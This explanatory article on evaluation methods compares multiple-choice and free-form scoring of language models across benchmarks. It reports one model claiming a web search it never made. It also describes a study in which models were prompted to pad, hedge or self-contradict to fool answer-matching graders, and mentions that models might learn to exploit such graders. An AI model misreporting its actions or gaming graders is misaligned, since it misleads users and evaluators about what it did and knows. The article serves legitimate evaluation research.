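Answer matching needs a second model, but in these experiments it cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost came from the tested models' responses, which were longer when the models were given options. A model typically solves the problem first and, if its answer isn't listed, tries again or goes through the options one by one.

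One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. Without answer options, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. None of the ten options is 2.89, so the multiple-choice version reveals that this answer is wrong, as in the problem about Janet's ducks.

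GSM-MC was far faster to run than its free-form original because Zhang and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, so the model didn't have to generate any text. Multiple choice loses this speed advantage when models reason at length before choosing.

### Why GSM-MC scores still track free-form scores

The correlation of 0.859 between GSM-MC and free-form scores doesn't contradict the π of 0.26 on MATH, because the correlation compares the total scores of many models, while π compares one model's results question by question. For the invented models X, Y and Z, multiple-choice and free-form scores have a correlation of exactly 1, although π is close to zero for all three.

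As with D-GEN, the models also differed so much in ability that a high correlation was easy to reach. Leading models may score only a point or two apart, and a correlation of 0.859 leaves about a quarter of the variation in scores unexplained. This correlation is therefore good evidence that multiple choice can sort models roughly by ability, but weak evidence that it can rank models with similar scores.

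The correlation was strong with every number of options from two to eight. With only two options, however, questions whose correct answer was A formed a separate cluster from those whose correct answer was B, because some models favoured A and others B. The clusters overlapped much more with four options. Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation only on GSM8K, so it isn't known whether it is as strong on the MATH problems that gave a π of 0.26.

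### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

The options can help a model most while it is still working on the problem. Raman and colleagues tested this on 15 benchmarks by changing when the options appeared:

- In free form, the model reasons and answers without ever seeing options.
- With options last, the model reasons without them, then sees the list and has to name a letter immediately.
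- With options first, the model sees the question and the list together, and then reasons.

Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-form performance when the options came last. When they came first, models above roughly 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher on multiple choice than in free form. Grading may explain some of that gap, because a program rather than a language model marked the free-form responses and could have missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

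A comparison between options first and options last largely avoids this problem, since both end in a letter. The researchers measured the extra benefit of reasoning over the question and options together as

E_QMC = (A_first − A_choices) − (A_last − 1/k)

A_first is accuracy with options first, A_choices is choices-only accuracy with reasoning, and k is the number of options. A_last is the share of questions the model gets right either in free form or with options last. Suppose each question has four options, and a model scores 90% with options first, 35% from the choices alone and 70% on A_last. Then E_QMC is (0.90 − 0.35) − (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.10, or 10 points. This is probably a cautious estimate, because the model could have answered some questions either from the choices alone or without the choices.

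All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive value, and the Qwen3 reasoning models had larger values than any model without reasoning training. Qwen3 was suitable for the test because its reasoning can be switched off for the final choice. Most reasoning models would start reasoning again once the options appeared, so showing them the options last wouldn't keep the options out of their reasoning.

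An evaluator who wants the simple grading of multiple choice can therefore show the options last, if the model can then choose one without further reasoning. For other models, answer matching avoids the problem by never showing the options.

Multiple choice can also mislead evaluators about what a model gets wrong. In the 2026 conference version of their work, Raman and colleagues report that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents its actual mistake.

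### The same question in four formats

Comparing two formats can't show whether a model's knowledge holds up more generally. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and free-form questions, with three paraphrases in every format. They counted a question as solved in a given format if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right.

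The 9-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. The gap between these figures exaggerates the model's inconsistency. A model that guessed would solve half of the true-or-false questions, so it would solve at least 50% of the questions in at least one format. The share solved in all four formats also can't exceed accuracy in the hardest format, filling in blanks, which was 24.8%.

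A fairer comparison counts only the questions the model answered correctly in fill-in-the-blank form. It also solved about half of those in all three other formats. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, so consistency improves with size, at least in this model family.

### Questions about images

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested the effect of both adding and removing options. They first added five distractors to each question in SimpleQA and in a similar benchmark with images. The language models' scores rose more than the know-or-guess model predicts. For example, asked for the date on which legislators introduced a resolution against the governor of South Dakota, Qwen2.5-72B answered 18 February 2021 without options but chose the correct date, 24 February 2022, with them. Both times it described a web search that it had not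 made.

They then rewrote existing multiple-choice benchmarks so that models no longer choose one option. The table shows five models' accuracy on MMMU, which has images, and on a sample of MMLU-Pro.

| Model | MMMU, multiple choice | MMMU, rewritten | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 59.5% | 84.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.2% | 55.5% | 78.7% | 63.8% |
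| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 56.1% | 81.2% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 57.7% | 78.3% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.3% | 51.6% | 75.4% | 64.4% |

GPT-5 stays first on both benchmarks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash moves from fourth to second on MMMU. On MMLU-Pro, the range of scores shrinks from 9 points to less than 4, and with 1,000 questions, most of the remaining differences could be due to chance.

Part of the drop comes from rewritten questions that still list every option but ask the model to mark each one true or false. These make up almost a fifth of the rewritten questions on each of these benchmarks. This format is stricter than choosing one option, and models tend to mark too many statements true. In a separate test on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5 marked more than one statement true in 72% of its wrong answers to such questions.

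Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, compared the multiple-choice and free-form rankings of seven models on questions about images. A language model graded the free-form answers. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.09, 0.52 or 0.67, depending on the dataset, which means the two formats agreed on the order of roughly 55%, 76% or 84% of model pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

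The low correlation of 0.09 is probably due in part to unstable multiple-choice scores. When the researchers changed only the labels and punctuation of that dataset's options, one model moved from second-lowest to first and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points, even with the effect of option order averaged out. In some layouts, such as "(A)", a tokenizer can merge the bracket and the letter into one token, and several models then did much worse. But rankings were most stable across layouts on the dataset with a correlation of 0.52, so layout can't explain all of the disagreement.

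### Medical questions

The medical evidence is more mixed. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, converted four medical benchmarks to free form and had a language model grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.7% with options and 49.2% without them, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 54.7% and 47.0%. But 7 of the 15 models, mostly small ones, scored at least 3 points higher in free form.

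Qwen2.5 7B scored 13.4% with options and 43.2% in free form, but this gap doesn't show that options make questions harder. Its multiple-choice score rose to 31.2% when the prompt asked it to reason first, so the low score reflects the prompt as well as the model's medical knowledge. The free-form versions also leave out the questions that a language model judged impossible to convert, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same material.

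### Training on multiple-choice questions

Training a model on multiple-choice questions can widen the gap between its multiple-choice and free-form scores. *Beyond Multiple Choice* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, once on multiple-choice questions and once on rewritten versions of them. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training | Multiple choice | Rewritten questions |
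|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Rewritten questions | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Multiple-choice training raised the usual benchmark score by 4 points and lowered the other score by 4. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that the model had improved. Training on the rewritten questions raised both scores, though part of the gain may come from practice with the true-or-false lists.

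Liu, Zheng and colleagues found no such damage to free-form answers when they trained GLM4-9B to imitate correct answers. Multiple-choice training raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%, while free-form accuracy stayed at 26.6% and accuracy at filling in blanks fell by 2 points. Training on an equally large mix of all four formats raised free-form accuracy to 30.7%.

In medicine, two models trained in similar ways had similar multiple-choice scores but very different free-form scores. AlphaMed, trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, scored 40.5% with options and 9.5% in free form. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained their own model from the same starting model and training set, and it scored 39.3% with options and 46.3% in free form. AlphaMed's free-form score rose to 24.5% when the prompt asked it to reason first, so it had not simply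 lost the knowledge. Multiple-choice training can harm free-form answers, but whether it does depends on details that these studies haven't isolated.

### Opinions and values

Opinion questions have no answer key, so the format can change only the opinions a model appears to hold. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular political questionnaire that asks how far people agree with 62 statements. Most earlier studies had forced language models to pick one of its four options. The models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and their forced answers depended on how the prompt demanded a choice. Their answers changed again when they could respond in free form.

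Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, reached a milder conclusion. They compared multiple-choice and open-ended answers on more than 300 topics and found large models relatively consistent, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Forced choices are therefore least trustworthy on the disputed topics that usually matter most to evaluators of political opinions. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

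### The limits of answer matching

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and others become vague. When Chandak and colleagues prepared MMLU-Pro questions for use without options, an automatic filter kept about 5,500 of 12,000, and human graders then accepted 493 of the 800 they examined. *Beyond Multiple Choice* reports that 48.9% of MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1% of MMMU questions are suitable for free-form answers.

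This filtering shortens the test and changes its mix of subjects. Questions with numerical answers usually pass the filter, while the graders' selection contained far fewer questions about law, psychology and history. A free-form score on the remaining questions therefore can't replace the original score for the whole benchmark.

Questions with several right answers also remain a problem. For example, a doctor may reasonably consider several diagnoses. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues allowed ranked lists of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro included the reference answer in 68.5% of cases, compared with 49.2% when it gave a single answer. Its lists averaged 3.4 items, so it had more chances to be right. For some tasks, checking an answer directly is easier than comparing it with a reference. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a program can check for one, but the model's network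 may look nothing like the one in the dataset.

A model might also learn to write responses that the matcher wrongly accepts. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) prompted two models to pad their responses, to offer several vague answers when unsure, or to give the correct answer early and contradict it later. They graded the responses with four matchers. These tricks usually lowered scores, but a few combinations raised them slightly.

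The choice of matcher mattered more. As a matcher, Gemma 2 2B gave inflated grades on GPQA Diamond and accepted every response in some groups of questions. Right-or-wrong grading was also less vulnerable to vague answers than partial credit. With GPT-4.1 mini as both test-taker and matcher, vague answers changed the verdict from wrong to right on 3.8% of GPQA Diamond's non-mathematical questions, but raised the score on 34.9% when partial credit was allowed.

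These results are reassuring about simple tricks, but the prompts were the same for every question, and nobody had optimised them against the matcher. Training a model on a matcher's verdicts would be a much harder test of the matcher.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

Once the chosen letters have been extracted, a program can score multiple-choice answers, so any two teams will calculate the same score and a model can't gain points by persuading a grader. A matching score also depends on which model does the grading, and companies can withdraw or change that model. Using a fixed open-weight matcher reduces this problem. In tests by Chandak and colleagues, switching between three matchers caused no significant changes in ranking. They still suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside matching scores, since a model that does well only on matching may be exploiting the matcher.

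Some real tasks also involve choosing from fixed options. A company may want a model to assign each complaint to one of six departments, or an assistant may have to pick one of several available tools. Testing these tasks without the options would be less realistic. However, Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of tasks resembled multiple-choice questions.

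Balepur and colleagues argue that evaluators can keep multiple choice but should improve it with methods from educational testing. Better questions would remove ambiguous answer keys and obvious clues. Choosing an answer would still be a different task from producing one, so the argument is strongest when evaluators want to measure how well a model chooses.

### Choosing a format

The right format depends on how someone will use the score.

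| Purpose | Suitable format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a small model during training | Multiple choice with a letter readout | Do not treat the score as free-form accuracy |
| Estimating how often users get a correct answer | Free form with answer matching | Use questions that are clear without options |
| Ranking closely matched chat models | Free form with answer matching | Report multiple choice alongside it |
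| Testing a task with a fixed set of choices | Multiple choice | Balance the order of the options |
| Testing maths or code | Free form, checked by a program | Make sure the program can read the answer |
| Testing questions with several right answers | Free form with a full list of references or a grading guide | Have people check rejected answers |
| Studying opinions and values | Free form | Use forced choices only as a comparison |

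An evaluator who can't grade free-form answers for a whole benchmark can run a few hundred suitable questions in both formats. This sample is enough to estimate π and the difference in accuracy between formats for each model, and to check whether models with very different accuracy change order. If the models are close, a few hundred questions won't settle their ranking in either format.
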